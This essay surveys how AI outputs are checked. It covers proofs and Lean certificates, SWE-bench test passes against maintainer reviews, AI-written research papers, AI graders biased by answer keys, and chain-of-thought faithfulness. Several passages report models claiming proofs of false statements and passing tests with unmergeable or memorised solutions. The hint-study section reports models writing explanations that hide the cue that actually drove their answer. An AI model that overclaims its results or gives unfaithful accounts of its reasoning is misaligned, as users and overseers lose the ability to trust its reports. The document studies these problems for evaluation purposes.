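IMO results show a similar change. Balunović, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested models on the 2025 problems for *MathArena*, and the best scored just under 40 per cent, although a special version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level that year. In July 2026 a gold medal required 29 points out of 42 (British Mathematical Olympiad, *IMO 2026 results*, 2026), and one member of the British team scored 42. Cline (2026), a company that makes a coding tool, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol also scored 42, from graders who did not know which model had written each proof. Cline is not an examining body, but it links to other groups that got the same result.

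### Proofs of false statements

The last column of the table shows why a high proof mark is not enough for research. Olympiad proof problems nearly always give a true statement, so contestants rarely need to doubt it. The MathArena researchers took statements from the abstracts of recent papers, altered them to make them false, and asked models to prove them. A model passed if it noticed that the statement was false or admitted that it had no proof. GPT-5.4 failed on 62 per cent of the 87 statements, weeks after scoring 95 per cent on the USAMO.

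We can work out what a claimed proof is worth before anyone has read it. Suppose a model claims a proof for every true statement. If it also claims one for 62 per cent of false statements, the claim multiplies the odds that the statement is true by only 1.6. For GPT-5.5, which failed on 28 per cent, the multiplier is 3.5. (A mathematician's own conjectures may be less misleading than statements that researchers falsified on purpose, in which case the claim would be worth more.)

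Mathematicians faced this problem in February 2026, when developers ran their models on First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI estimated that its model had solved at least five, and withdrew its claim to have solved another after outside experts commented. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt says the models together solved "maybe eight" and also produced thousands of pages of garbage. He describes two typical faults. A model cites a published theorem as if it were stronger than it is, or it makes the crucial mistake deep inside a tedious calculation. Both are easy to miss, as Kempe's was, so a reader has to check every line of such a proof.

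### What a machine-checked proof settles

Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or a model can write a proof that a computer checks. The statement and every step have to be in Lean's formal notation. A small program at its core accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. Lean would reject a proof with a mistake like Kempe's, because he would have had to prove that the second swap still works after the first. Georges Gonthier completed a proof of the four-colour theorem in a similar system, Coq, in 2005.

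A computer can check a proof of a formal statement, but it can't check whether that statement is what the author meant to prove. If someone types 16/65 = 1/5 into Lean without specifying the kind of number, Lean treats the numbers as natural numbers and rounds the division down. Both sides are then 0, so Lean accepts a proof that they are equal. Every step is valid and the statement is true, but it isn't about fractions. A mathematician still has to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and decide whether it matches the intended theorem.

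Checking that a formal statement matches the text is much less work than reading the proof. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* announced solutions to ten open problems by an early version of its Astra model. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then wrote a Lean proof of each argument. The manuscripts run to 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that a reader who trusts Lean only has to compare twelve formal statements with the text. OpenAI's files listed these statements as "agent-reviewed", which means that at that point AI had done the comparison too.

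Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. Experts who read the manuscripts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit, although OpenAI had said that nobody had made progress on the main problems for at least a decade. This is a serious complaint about the manuscripts, but it gives no reason to doubt the theorems.

Until recently, few research proofs came with this kind of certificate. In MathArena's tests of spring 2026, GPT-5.5 could write a Lean proof for only 17 per cent of 41 statements from new papers, and no other model did better. In May, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI sent the proof to independent mathematicians, who wrote a 19-page companion paper. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine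 that the model reasons as a human would, and that humans don't use Lean when they reason. That may be a fair account of how the model found the proof, but readers still need a way to check the result.

### Code that passes its tests

Programmers can check a program automatically by running it on examples and comparing the results with the expected ones. Such tests are far easier to write than a Lean proof. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark widely used until 2026, works this way. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the benchmark's 500 tasks, which come from 12 open-source Python projects. In each task, a model receives a bug report and changes the code, and the change counts as right if it passes the tests.

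In a real project, a maintainer reads each proposed change and decides whether to merge it into the code. In August 2025 METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared this standard with passing tests on 18 tasks from large open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the tests 38 per cent of the time, but METR's staff found that none of the passing changes they reviewed could be merged as written.

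METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) repeated the comparison on smaller changes with better judges. Four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 tasks, without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had merged years before.

The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those human changes. All 47 had been accepted the first time, so a good part of any rejection rate comes from differences between reviewers, changed standards or the artificial setting. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. After this correction, the maintainers' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below the test pass rates on average, and roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests would not have been merged.

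In the uncorrected figures, the models passed the tests in 265 of 475 attempts, or 56 per cent, and the maintainers would have merged about 21 per cent of all attempts. They would not have merged the other 79 per cent, and 35 of those 79 percentage points were attempts that had passed the tests, so g is 35/79, or 0.44. Passing the tests thus multiplied the odds that a maintainer would merge a change by about 2.3, while a right answer to a physics question in the Durham audit multiplied the odds that the solution was free of errors by 4.5.

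Maintainers may refuse to merge a change that works. They gave one of three main reasons for a rejection: the change did not fix the fault, it broke something else, or the code was poor in style or ignored the project's conventions. The tests had missed a real error only in rejections of the first two kinds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced more changes than its predecessor that passed the tests without fixing the fault, while GPT-5's changes did noticeably worse than those of the Claude models on style and conventions.

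METR does not treat its result as a limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer would revise a change after getting review comments. The rates for current models may well be better, since the newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is now a year old, and moving from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 mostly improved the quality of the code.

Tests can also reject working code. *Passing tests are not enough* (Baker, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its case against SWE-bench Verified on 23 February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4 per cent of them, about 82 tasks or 16 per cent of the whole benchmark, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so they could pass from memory. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark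 "Flawed".

The tests are too strict because programmers write them to confirm particular changes, not to define every acceptable solution, as OpenAI explains in a later post. For example, if a report asks for a clearer error message and the test looks for the exact words the original programmer chose, a better message fails.

METR found far fewer wrongful failures than OpenAI. Its maintainers reviewed 31 failed changes on 27 tasks and would have merged a failed change on only one task. The two findings are compatible because OpenAI deliberately examined tasks that models kept failing, where faulty tests are concentrated, and counted tests that could reject a correct solution. METR counted cases where a model's solution failed the tests but a maintainer would have merged it.

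### Research questions given to AI agents

A research paper has no set of tests. The closest narrow check is whether the experiments ran and the reported numbers match them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent (a model that can run programs and browse the web by itself) the central question from each of two good papers that were not yet public. An author of each paper then reviewed the agent's version as if for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each paper, plus computing time for experiments.

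The agents did all the engineering without help. They repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a script that reproduces every result. The researchers read the logs and found no attempt to make the results look better than they were. The agents dropped their more attractive claims when the evidence went against them, and caught five false reports by their helper agents before these reached the papers.

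Both reviewers rejected the papers:

| Criterion | Paper on AI personas | Paper on data shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6 | 1 of 6 |

Only "quality" is close to soundness, and the second paper clearly failed there. The task was to design a method that uses signals from inside a model to detect when new data no longer resemble the data the model was built for. The agent tried several signals, none of which worked well, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Every experiment may have been correct, but together they did not support the conclusion, and checking the code or the numbers would not have shown that.

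The other complaints concern faults that a sound paper can also have. The reviewers found the writing dense, the data narrow and hand-picked, and the contribution small compared with earlier work. Both papers also ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which is enough for NeurIPS to reject a paper without review.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own answers to the same questions and knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A second run on the data-shift question, using GPT-5.6 Sol and different surrounding software, found more realistic data but failed in much the same way. Anonymous conference review, the usual alternative, also has problems. When NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees, the committees disagreed on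 about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected on a second try. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that get in.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the human reviewers later named. One of them told the agent that a negative result on six hand-made statistics did not prove its general claim. The agent responded to such criticism by adding qualifications and never started again with a new idea, though it had more than half of its budget for model use left. The second paper's AI reviewer returned "weak reject" ten times in a row. Kirgis and colleagues caution that they can't tell from two bad papers whether the reviewer recognizes good research or would have rejected anything.

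## How knowing the answer distorts judgement of the argument

A grader that passes any argument with a right conclusion is harder to detect than one that rejects everything, because many of those arguments are sound and most of its verdicts may be correct. Psychologists have studied this tendency in people since the 1920s, and experiments from 2026 found it in AI models that grade solutions.

Trippas, Kellen and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning*, give the example "All flowers have petals; all roses have petals; therefore, all roses are flowers." Many people call this argument valid, apparently because they know that roses are flowers. But it is invalid. An argument of the same form would show that bats are birds, since all birds and all bats have wings.

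### Believable conclusions

*Belief bias* is the tendency to judge an argument by how believable its conclusion is. The standard experiment is from Evans, Barston and Pollard's *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning* (1983). They gave 24 students at Plymouth Polytechnic short passages, each containing two premises, and asked whether a conclusion followed if everything in the passage was true.

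One of their valid arguments has the premises that no cigarettes are inexpensive and that some addictive things are inexpensive, and the conclusion that some addictive things are not cigarettes. Swapping "cigarettes" and "addictive things" throughout keeps the argument valid, but the conclusion becomes that some cigarettes are not addictive, which few people believe. Swapping them only in the conclusion makes either argument invalid. The researchers could therefore test every combination of validity and believability with the same few words. They ran the experiment three times, and the table gives the percentage of arguments that students accepted as valid.

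| Argument | Conclusion | First experiment (24 students) | Second (64) | Third (32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | Believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid | Unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid | Believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid | Unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, students accepted 92 per cent of both the valid and the invalid arguments when the conclusion was believable, so their acceptance gave no information about validity. When the conclusion was unbelievable, they accepted 46 per cent of valid arguments and 8 per cent of invalid ones, so their acceptance multiplied the odds that an argument was valid by almost 6. The later experiments had less extreme results, but acceptance of a believable conclusion still multiplied those odds by only 1.3 or 1.4.

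The bias also appeared in a group that saw only the premises, so it did not depend on the passages. It persisted in the third experiment, even though the instructions stressed that students should say "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the information given.

Evans and colleagues suggest that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. The students' explanations partly fit this. In the second experiment, 24 of the 29 students who accepted a valid argument for an unbelievable conclusion mentioned both premises when explaining their answer, compared with 1 of the 19 who rejected it. But students might also decide first and make up the explanation afterwards. Alternatively, students may have misunderstood what "follows" means. The premises of the invalid arguments don't contradict the conclusion, so students may have felt free to go by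 what they already believed.

### Poorer reasoning or a lower standard

Most theories of belief bias hold that people distinguish valid from invalid arguments better when they doubt the conclusion. A rival account holds that people distinguish them equally well either way, but accept arguments more readily when they believe the conclusion.

Acceptance rates alone can be misleading about how well a reader tells valid arguments from invalid ones. Suppose valid arguments seem stronger to her on average, though with a lot of overlap, and she accepts any argument that seems stronger than a certain cutoff. With the cutoff midway between the two averages, she might accept 69 per cent of valid arguments and 31 per cent of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If she lowers the cutoff for believable conclusions, she might accept 93 and 69 per cent, a gap of 24 points, though she is no worse at telling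 the arguments apart.

To separate ability from the cutoff, Trippas and colleagues reanalysed 22 studies in which 993 people had also rated their confidence. Overall, believability did not change people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments, although its effect seemed to vary with how well they reasoned. *Belief bias is response bias* (Stephens, Dunn and Hayes, 2019) also favours the view that people apply a lower cutoff to believable conclusions. A lower cutoff alone would not easily explain the two equal figures of 92 per cent in the 1983 experiment, but each rests on only 24 answers.

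The dispute has limited importance for anyone who relies on a reader's verdicts. In the example, the reader's acceptance of an argument multiplies the odds that it is valid by 2.2 with the middle cutoff, but by only 1.35 with the lower cutoff. Her acceptance of an argument with a believable conclusion is therefore weaker evidence of validity, even if she reasons just as well. Her rejection is stronger evidence of invalidity, because a lenient reader who still rejects an argument has probably seen something wrong with it.

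### Judging a decision by its result

People also judge decisions by how they turn out. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) described a 55-year-old man whose chest pain had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. His physician decided to operate. The operation succeeded in one version of the case, and the man died in the other.

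Twenty students rated the physician's decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had made the same choice with the same information. Each student saw both versions, separated by other cases, and some said they had repeated their earlier rating, so the experiment may understate the effect. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people who each saw only one outcome, and again found that outcomes affected the ratings.

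A result can be legitimate evidence about a decision. If we don't know what a surgeon knew, a patient's death makes it more likely that he ignored a warning sign. Baron and Hershey therefore told the students everything relevant, and in another experiment used bets on a fair roulette wheel, where there is nothing more to know. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated a man's decision to give up a guaranteed $100 for an even chance of $200 at 3.0 if he won and −8.9 if he lost.

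The researchers also asked eight of the students in the first experiment whether outcomes should count. Seven said no but showed the bias anyway. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcomes, but each had given higher average ratings to the decisions that turned out well.

### AI graders with the correct answer

*The Answer Is Not the Argument*, a paper by Durham physicists, uses its 237 solutions mainly to test graders. Eight AI models, ranging from the fairly weak Qwen3-32B to Claude Fable 5, read each solution and reported whether it contained a false statement and, if so, at which step. Sometimes the graders saw only the question and the solution. Sometimes the researchers also gave them the correct answer but called it unverified and told them not to trust it. In another condition the researchers certified the answer, telling the graders it was correct, but warned them that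 a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

The researchers measured *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of flawed solutions that a grader flags and the share of error-free ones that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. The mean for the eight graders was 0.637 with the answer hidden, 0.712 with it offered and 0.796 with it certified. A program that only compared final answers, without reading any of the steps, would have scored 0.888, so the graders' higher scores don't necessarily mean that they judged the reasoning better.

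Most of the improvement in finding errors came on solutions with wrong answers, which a program that only compared final answers would catch just as well. Giving graders the certified answer raised the share of these solutions they flagged by 29.9 percentage points. Qwen3-32B then caught 96 per cent of them and Fable 5 caught 99 per cent, although Qwen's balanced accuracy was only 0.528 when the answer was hidden, compared with 0.844 for Fable 5.

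On the 24 solutions with a right answer and an error, graders flagged an average of about 52 per cent when the answer was hidden and about 44 per cent when it was certified. With so few solutions, the true change could be anything from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the experiment gives no evidence that certification helps but doesn't establish that it hurts. Most of the errors were slips corrected later in the solution or side remarks that did not affect the answer, so missing them is less serious. But graders also flagged the two solutions with no valid argument less often when the answer was certified, 56 per cent of the time compared with 88 per cent, though two solutions are too few to show much.

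Certification did reduce false alarms, with graders passing 76 per cent of the error-free solutions instead of 66 per cent. The two changes nearly cancelled out, so balanced accuracy among solutions with right answers rose only from 0.586 to 0.597.

### False certificates

Solutions with right answers also differ in other ways from those with wrong answers, so the Durham researchers ran another test that kept each solution the same and changed only the answer they certified as correct. Seven of the eight graders took part.

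For 82 flawed solutions with wrong answers, the researchers certified each solution's wrong answer as correct. Graders flagged these solutions 65.9 percentage points less often than when the true answer was certified, and 38.9 points less often than when they were given no answer. Graders that were good at the task were also affected. Fable 5 flagged 83 per cent of these solutions when it was given no answer and 19 per cent when the wrong answer was certified.

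The graders could often find the error when the answer was hidden, and in 177 cases a grader correctly identified the first false step. When it graded the same solution afresh with the true answer certified as correct, it passed the solution in only 2 of those cases. When the solution's own wrong answer was certified as correct, it passed the solution in 98 of them.

The researchers also took 50 error-free solutions and, for each, certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 percentage points. A grader that trusted the certificate had to conclude that the solution was wrong somewhere, and could reasonably have blamed the final answer. But in 83 per cent of the new flags, graders blamed an earlier step, which the researchers had labelled as error-free. A reader who didn't know about the false certificate would take such a report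 for careful checking.

A wrong answer can also be marked correct by accident, because answer keys such as HLE's contain errors. If a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, a grader that trusts the key may pass a solution whose error it would otherwise have found.

### Checking every step

If seeing the correct answer helped graders check the argument itself, it should improve their verdicts on individual steps. *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on PRMBench, a benchmark for finding faulty steps in solutions. Four models judged the same solutions with and without the correct answer, and the study compared their accuracy on redundant steps, invalid steps and steps that overlook something, such as a condition.

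Knowing the answer made no significant difference in 11 of the 12 comparisons and had a negligible effect in the other. No model's accuracy on logically invalid steps changed by more than about one percentage point. The models were all small or inexpensive ones, such as GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, so stronger models might make better use of the answer.

The Durham graders located errors somewhat better when the answer was certified, naming the first false step in 38 per cent of flawed solutions, compared with 26 per cent when the answer was hidden. Part of that gain came from flagging more solutions, which gave them more chances to name the right step by luck. They also placed the error too late in the solution more often, as one might expect of graders working backwards from a wrong conclusion.

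### Pupils who are right for the wrong reason

In schools, missing an error of this kind can leave a pupil with a wrong rule for years. In *Catching The Correct Answer Trap*, Imran and Bulathwela (2026) tested whether AI tutors would notice such rules. They used 20,964 answers, each with a short explanation, from real pupils to 15 mathematics questions on the learning platform Eedi. Experts had judged 343 of the explanations flawed even though the answers were right.

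For example, a pupil might work out (−8) − (−5) by writing that 8 minus 5 is 3 and that the answer is −3 because there are negatives. That answer is right, but the same rule also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), where the correct answer is 3. This question and one about equivalent fractions accounted for 71 per cent of the 343 cases, because common mistakes give the right answer with the numbers in those questions. The equation 2y = 24 produced almost no such cases, since people who misunderstand it seldom arrive at 12.

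The researchers trained two small language models on labelled answers from the same platform. These models recognized wrong answers almost perfectly but caught fewer than 58 per cent of the misconceptions behind right ones. An exploratory analysis suggested that when a model missed a misconception, the pupil's answer had influenced its verdict more than the explanation had. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger model with no special training for the task, caught 84 per cent of the 61 misconceptions in the test set. It also flagged some pupils whose reasoning was sound. Because misconceptions behind right answers are rare, the researchers estimate that it would raise about four false alarms for every real case.

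The pupils' explanations may also be harder to judge when the answer is right, for instance if they are shorter. Imran and Bulathwela also gave Gemini competition mathematics solutions that models had written and people had checked for errors. Gemini detected 93.5 per cent of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 83 per cent of those with right ones. This gap is much smaller than the one false certificates produced, perhaps because nobody had told Gemini which answers were right.

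### When trusting the answer is reasonable

An AI tutor that assumes a right answer comes from sound reasoning is usually correct. On the Eedi questions, about 97 per cent of right answers had sound explanations. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* also accepts that it can be rational for a grader to rely on an answer it has good reason to trust. Among the Durham solutions, a right answer divides the odds of an error by about 4.5.

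A right answer can justify dropping a doubtful objection to a solution, but seldom a clear one. Suppose a grader estimates a 70 per cent chance that an error it suspects is real, and then learns that the answer is right. If the errors it suspects are as likely as any others to spoil an answer, its estimate should fall to 34 per cent, and passing the solution is reasonable. If its estimate was 90 per cent, it should fall only to 67 per cent, and the grader should flag the solution.

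This defence applies poorly to the Plymouth students. They had to judge only whether the conclusion followed, and the researchers had made sure that believable conclusions followed no more often than unbelievable ones. It applies even less to the people who rated the roulette bets, because the result of the spin was no evidence of how good the decision was.

A simple program can already catch wrong answers, so people need an AI grader for the solutions that pass this check. In the Durham set, these are 130 error-free solutions and 24 flawed ones. With the answer certified as correct, the average grader passed 76 per cent of the error-free solutions and 56 per cent of the flawed ones. A pass therefore raised the probability that a solution was free of errors only from 84 to 88 per cent. A grader that relied entirely on the answer would pass all 154 and leave the probability at 84 per cent.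 It would be right about most of them but useless, because it would catch none of the flawed solutions it was needed to find.

Relying on the answer also makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. A grader might only compare final answers without its users knowing. On the full Durham set, a pass from such a grader multiplies the odds of an error-free solution by 4.5, and so does learning that the answer is right. Someone who treated these as two independent findings would put the probability of an error-free solution at 96 per cent. The correct figure is 84 per cent, because the pass adds no information once the answer is known to be right.

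### Judging before the answer is shown

Warning graders about the problem does not solve it. The Plymouth students had explicit instructions to judge by logic, most of the students Baron and Hershey asked knew that outcomes shouldn't count, and the Durham researchers included a warning whenever they certified an answer.

A better remedy is blind grading, in which the grader commits to a verdict before learning the correct answer. The Durham team tried this, then let graders revise their verdicts after seeing the certified answer. Of the solutions they had initially passed, graders flagged 94 per cent of those with wrong answers but only 18 per cent of the flawed ones with right answers.

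Graders who saw the answer also withdrew flags from solutions with right answers. Compared with reconsidering without the answer, seeing it increased withdrawals by 41 percentage points on error-free solutions, where the flags were false alarms, and by 19 points on flawed ones, where the flags were correct. Anyone who wants to assess the argument should therefore keep the grader's original verdict, even if the grader later revises it. They can then combine that verdict with the answer themselves and count each piece of evidence once.

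Blind grading keeps the answer key from influencing the verdict, but it doesn't improve a weak grader's ability to judge the physics. It also isn't completely blind, because the solution states its final answer, and a grader that can solve the problem will know whether that answer is right.

It is unclear whether hiding the conclusion as well would help. Lambell, Evans and Handley (1999) point out in *Belief Bias, Logical Reasoning and Presentation Order on the Syllogistic Evaluation Task* that, in the 1983 study, better reasoning was associated with referring to the premises first. Starting with the premises may help, or good reasoners may tend to start there. When the Durham researchers showed graders one step at a time and hid the rest, mean balanced accuracy fell slightly, from 0.637 to 0.614, and graders named the first false step in 20 per cent of flawed solutions instead of 26. This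 is not a clean test of hiding the conclusion, because the graders also had to give a separate verdict on every step. A grader that wrongly objects to one sound step in fifty, for example, will flag about a fifth of error-free ten-step solutions.

Schools have long given separate marks for the answer and the method. In a follow-up study, *The Correct Answer Trap* (2026), Imran and Bulathwela gave AI graders a mark scheme that described the expected method. They also let the graders report that an explanation was too brief to judge, which is often fair, since the pupils wrote an average of 16 words. With the mark scheme, the open model Gemma 4 wrongly flagged 18 per cent of sound explanations, down from 25 per cent without it, but it caught 84 per cent of the misconceptions either way.

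Even then, Gemma would raise about eight false alarms for every misconception it found, which is too many for a teacher to follow up. The researchers therefore propose that the tutor ask the pupil another question before it involves the teacher. They have generated a few questions but have not yet tried them on pupils. For the pupil who got (−8) − (−5) right by the wrong rule, the question (−5) − (−8) would be enough, and the tutor could mark the answer without judging an explanation.

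## Whether a model's written reasoning produces its answer

Even when a model's explanation of its answer is sound, a reader can't tell from the text alone whether it describes how the model got there. Suppose a model is asked to multiply 47 by 86, and writes that 47 × 80 is 3,760, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the two add up to 4,042. It may get the answer by adding the two products it has just written. But the question is still part of its input, so it may also work out the answer directly from the question, or recall it from training. The written steps would be the same in all three cases.

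Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what actually led the model to its answer. Unfaithful reasoning can lead a reader to overestimate or underestimate the model. The text may give a sound argument when the answer came from a shortcut, as with the pupil who struck out the sixes in her head and then wrote that she had divided by 16. Her argument establishes the answer, but a reader will expect too much of her on the next fraction. The text may also contain an error that the model didn't make in computing its answer. If the model writes that 47 × 6 is 292 and still answers 4,042, a grader should fail the text, but may wrongly conclude that the model can't multiply.

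To find out whether a model uses its text, researchers change the question or the text and observe what happens to the answer.

### Hints in the question

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a typical experiment with hints. A model first answers a multiple-choice question without a hint. The researchers then pick another option at random, say C, and add a line such as "A stanford professor thinks the answer is C" to the question. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the professor.

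Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can follow a cue to an answer and then justify the answer on other grounds. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested models trained to reason. Those models mentioned the hints that had influenced them less than half the time, according to *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026).

Newer studies suggest that no single rate of faithfulness holds for all models and hints. *Lie to Me* (2026), a hint study of reasoning models, notes that an earlier comparison, which used only hints that invite the model to agree with the user, found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than models without that training. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) states its main finding in its title. Written reasoning can also be unfaithful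 without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that models justified answers to ordinary questions without disclosing the biases behind them, and sometimes used a plainly illogical step to simplify a problem. Models trained to reason still did this, but less often.

A hint test looks for cases where a model takes a shortcut but writes a plausible explanation. If the model's first answer was right, the hinted answer is wrong, so any explanation that argues for it must contain an error that a careful reader could find. A correct hint is a bigger problem because the explanation can then be flawless. Suppose a model gives 100 right answers with sound explanations. It reached 80 of them by a method that works 95 per cent of the time and 20 by a shortcut that works half the time. A reader who trusts all the explanations will expect 95 per cent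 accuracy on similar questions, but the true figure is 86 per cent.

Written reasoning that doesn't mention a hint isn't always unfaithful. Models sometimes change their answers when asked the same question again. If a model does so on 6 of 100 four-option questions, about two of the changes will land on the hinted option by chance, and the reasoning should not mention the hint because it had no effect. A hint can also influence the answer through the text. The professor's opinion may lead the model to look for evidence for C, and the evidence it writes down may then decide the answer. In that case the text did produce the answer, although it leaves out why the model considered C.

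### Changing the steps

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) tested whether models use their written reasoning by inserting a mistake into it, letting the model continue from there, and checking whether the final answer changed. If it did, the model was probably using the text. When the reasoning led to a wrong number that was not among the answer options, the model often picked the closest option.

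An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because a model can either correct an inserted error or ignore it. If someone changes 3,760 to 3,960 and the model writes "wait, that should be 3,760", it has used the step even though the answer stays the same. If it still gives the original answer, 4,042, without mentioning the error, the answer probably didn't depend on that step.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, scored each reasoning step separately. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, cut the reasoning off there, prompted the model for its final answer, and measured how much the change shifted the probability of its original answer. They did this with the earlier steps intact, to test whether the model needed the step, and again with the numbers in the earlier steps also changed, to test whether the step could lead to the answer by itself. A step's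 score is the average size of the two effects.

On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60 per cent of the steps written by the open model Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, so changing them moved the probability of the answer by at most half a percentage point on average. The share was about 35 per cent for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30 per cent for Nemotron3-Super-120B, both larger models. Most of these low-scoring steps were intermediate calculations, and some were checks of earlier work. Nemotron kept most of its accuracy when the researchers deleted the lowest-scoring half of its steps and gave it back the rest, but its accuracy quickly collapsed when they deleted the highest-scoring steps.

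But a low score doesn't prove that a step was useless. A model given only the first step of a ten-step solution may be unable to give the final result, whether or not someone has altered that step. The step then scores close to zero even if the other nine depend on it. Deleting steps from a finished solution has a similar weakness. Without the line "47 × 80 = 3,760", the model can still find 3,760 in a later sum. Zhao and colleagues accept that their method may miss some causal routes.

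The paper's training experiment provides better evidence of surplus text. A smaller Nemotron model, trained on 300 solutions with the weakest half of the steps removed, still solved 88 per cent of the held-back MATH problems, but used an average of 488 tokens (the pieces in which a model writes) instead of 732. The paper calls this a 66 per cent reduction, but by its own figures it is 33 per cent.

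The researchers could also change whether a model used a step. They measured the average difference in the model's internal activity between high-scoring and low-scoring steps, then added that difference while the model was processing a step. In cases where one small model had ignored planted errors and answered correctly, this adjustment made its answer wrong 55 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for a random adjustment of the same size. In other cases, where a model had written a correct check but ignored it and answered wrongly, the adjustment recovered the right answer about half the time at best.

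Different tests of faithfulness may give different results for the same model. Some researchers alter the written reasoning, while others make the model unlearn the knowledge behind a step and see whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) finds that the two kinds of faithfulness are related but asymmetric, so training a model to improve one may not improve the other equally.

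### Traces from the wrong maze

Subbarao Kambhampati's group studied models whose written reasoning had nothing to do with the problem. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a trace and a correct path. The trace listed the operations of A*, a standard search algorithm that explores the most promising cells first. The group used these traces because a program could check every operation, whereas ordinary language leaves room for interpretation.

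The researchers trained a second model on shuffled traces, pairing each maze with the trace from a different maze. They trained a third model on mazes and paths alone. Each model trained on 500,000 mazes, then attempted 1,000 new mazes of the same kind.

| Trace in training | Right paths | Right paths with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | – |
| Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| From another maze | 83.3% | 0% |

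The model trained on shuffled traces wrote an invalid trace every time, yet it found the path slightly more often than the model trained on correct traces. In a second experiment, which used more cave-like mazes, the model trained on shuffled traces found 89 per cent of the paths and the other model found 56 per cent.

This is the clearest case of a model solving a problem correctly while writing unsound reasoning. The traces in training had no connection to the mazes, so the model must have learned to find the path from the maze itself. Yet the model trained without traces rarely succeeded, so the traces helped even though their content was irrelevant. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that the traces help by following a consistent pattern. As they shuffled a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered.

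Even models trained on correct traces sometimes found a right path after an invalid trace. Invalid traces preceded about 2 per cent of right answers on familiar mazes and, in another experiment, 48 per cent of right answers on mazes that needed longer searches than any in training. But one illegal operation in a trace of several thousand tokens makes the whole trace invalid, so many of these traces may still have guided the model well enough.

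The shuffled traces show that text can help a model without meaning anything, but they don't show that large commercial models work this way. A model can't learn to use what it writes from shuffled traces, but it might from ordinary training text, where most worked solutions do lead to their answers. The group also trained an existing eight-billion-parameter model on the same data and got largely similar results, but that model is still small and the task is artificial.

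### Dots instead of words

A row of dots contains even less information than the wrong trace. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), researchers at New York University found that models could use dots as *filler tokens* in place of readable steps. A model performs new calculations at each dot, and later calculations can draw on them, but it can't write down an intermediate result in a dot. *Unlocking the Working Memory of Large Language Models for Latent Reasoning* (2026) points out that this finding concerned artificial tasks and required a special form of training.

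Some later models benefit from filler without that training. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), the open model Kimi K2 had to recall two facts and add them. It was right 27.3 per cent of the time when it answered immediately and 35.6 per cent when 50 counting tokens came between the question and the answer. Filler before the question did not help, as one would expect, because a model that reads from left to right can't work on a question it hasn't reached.

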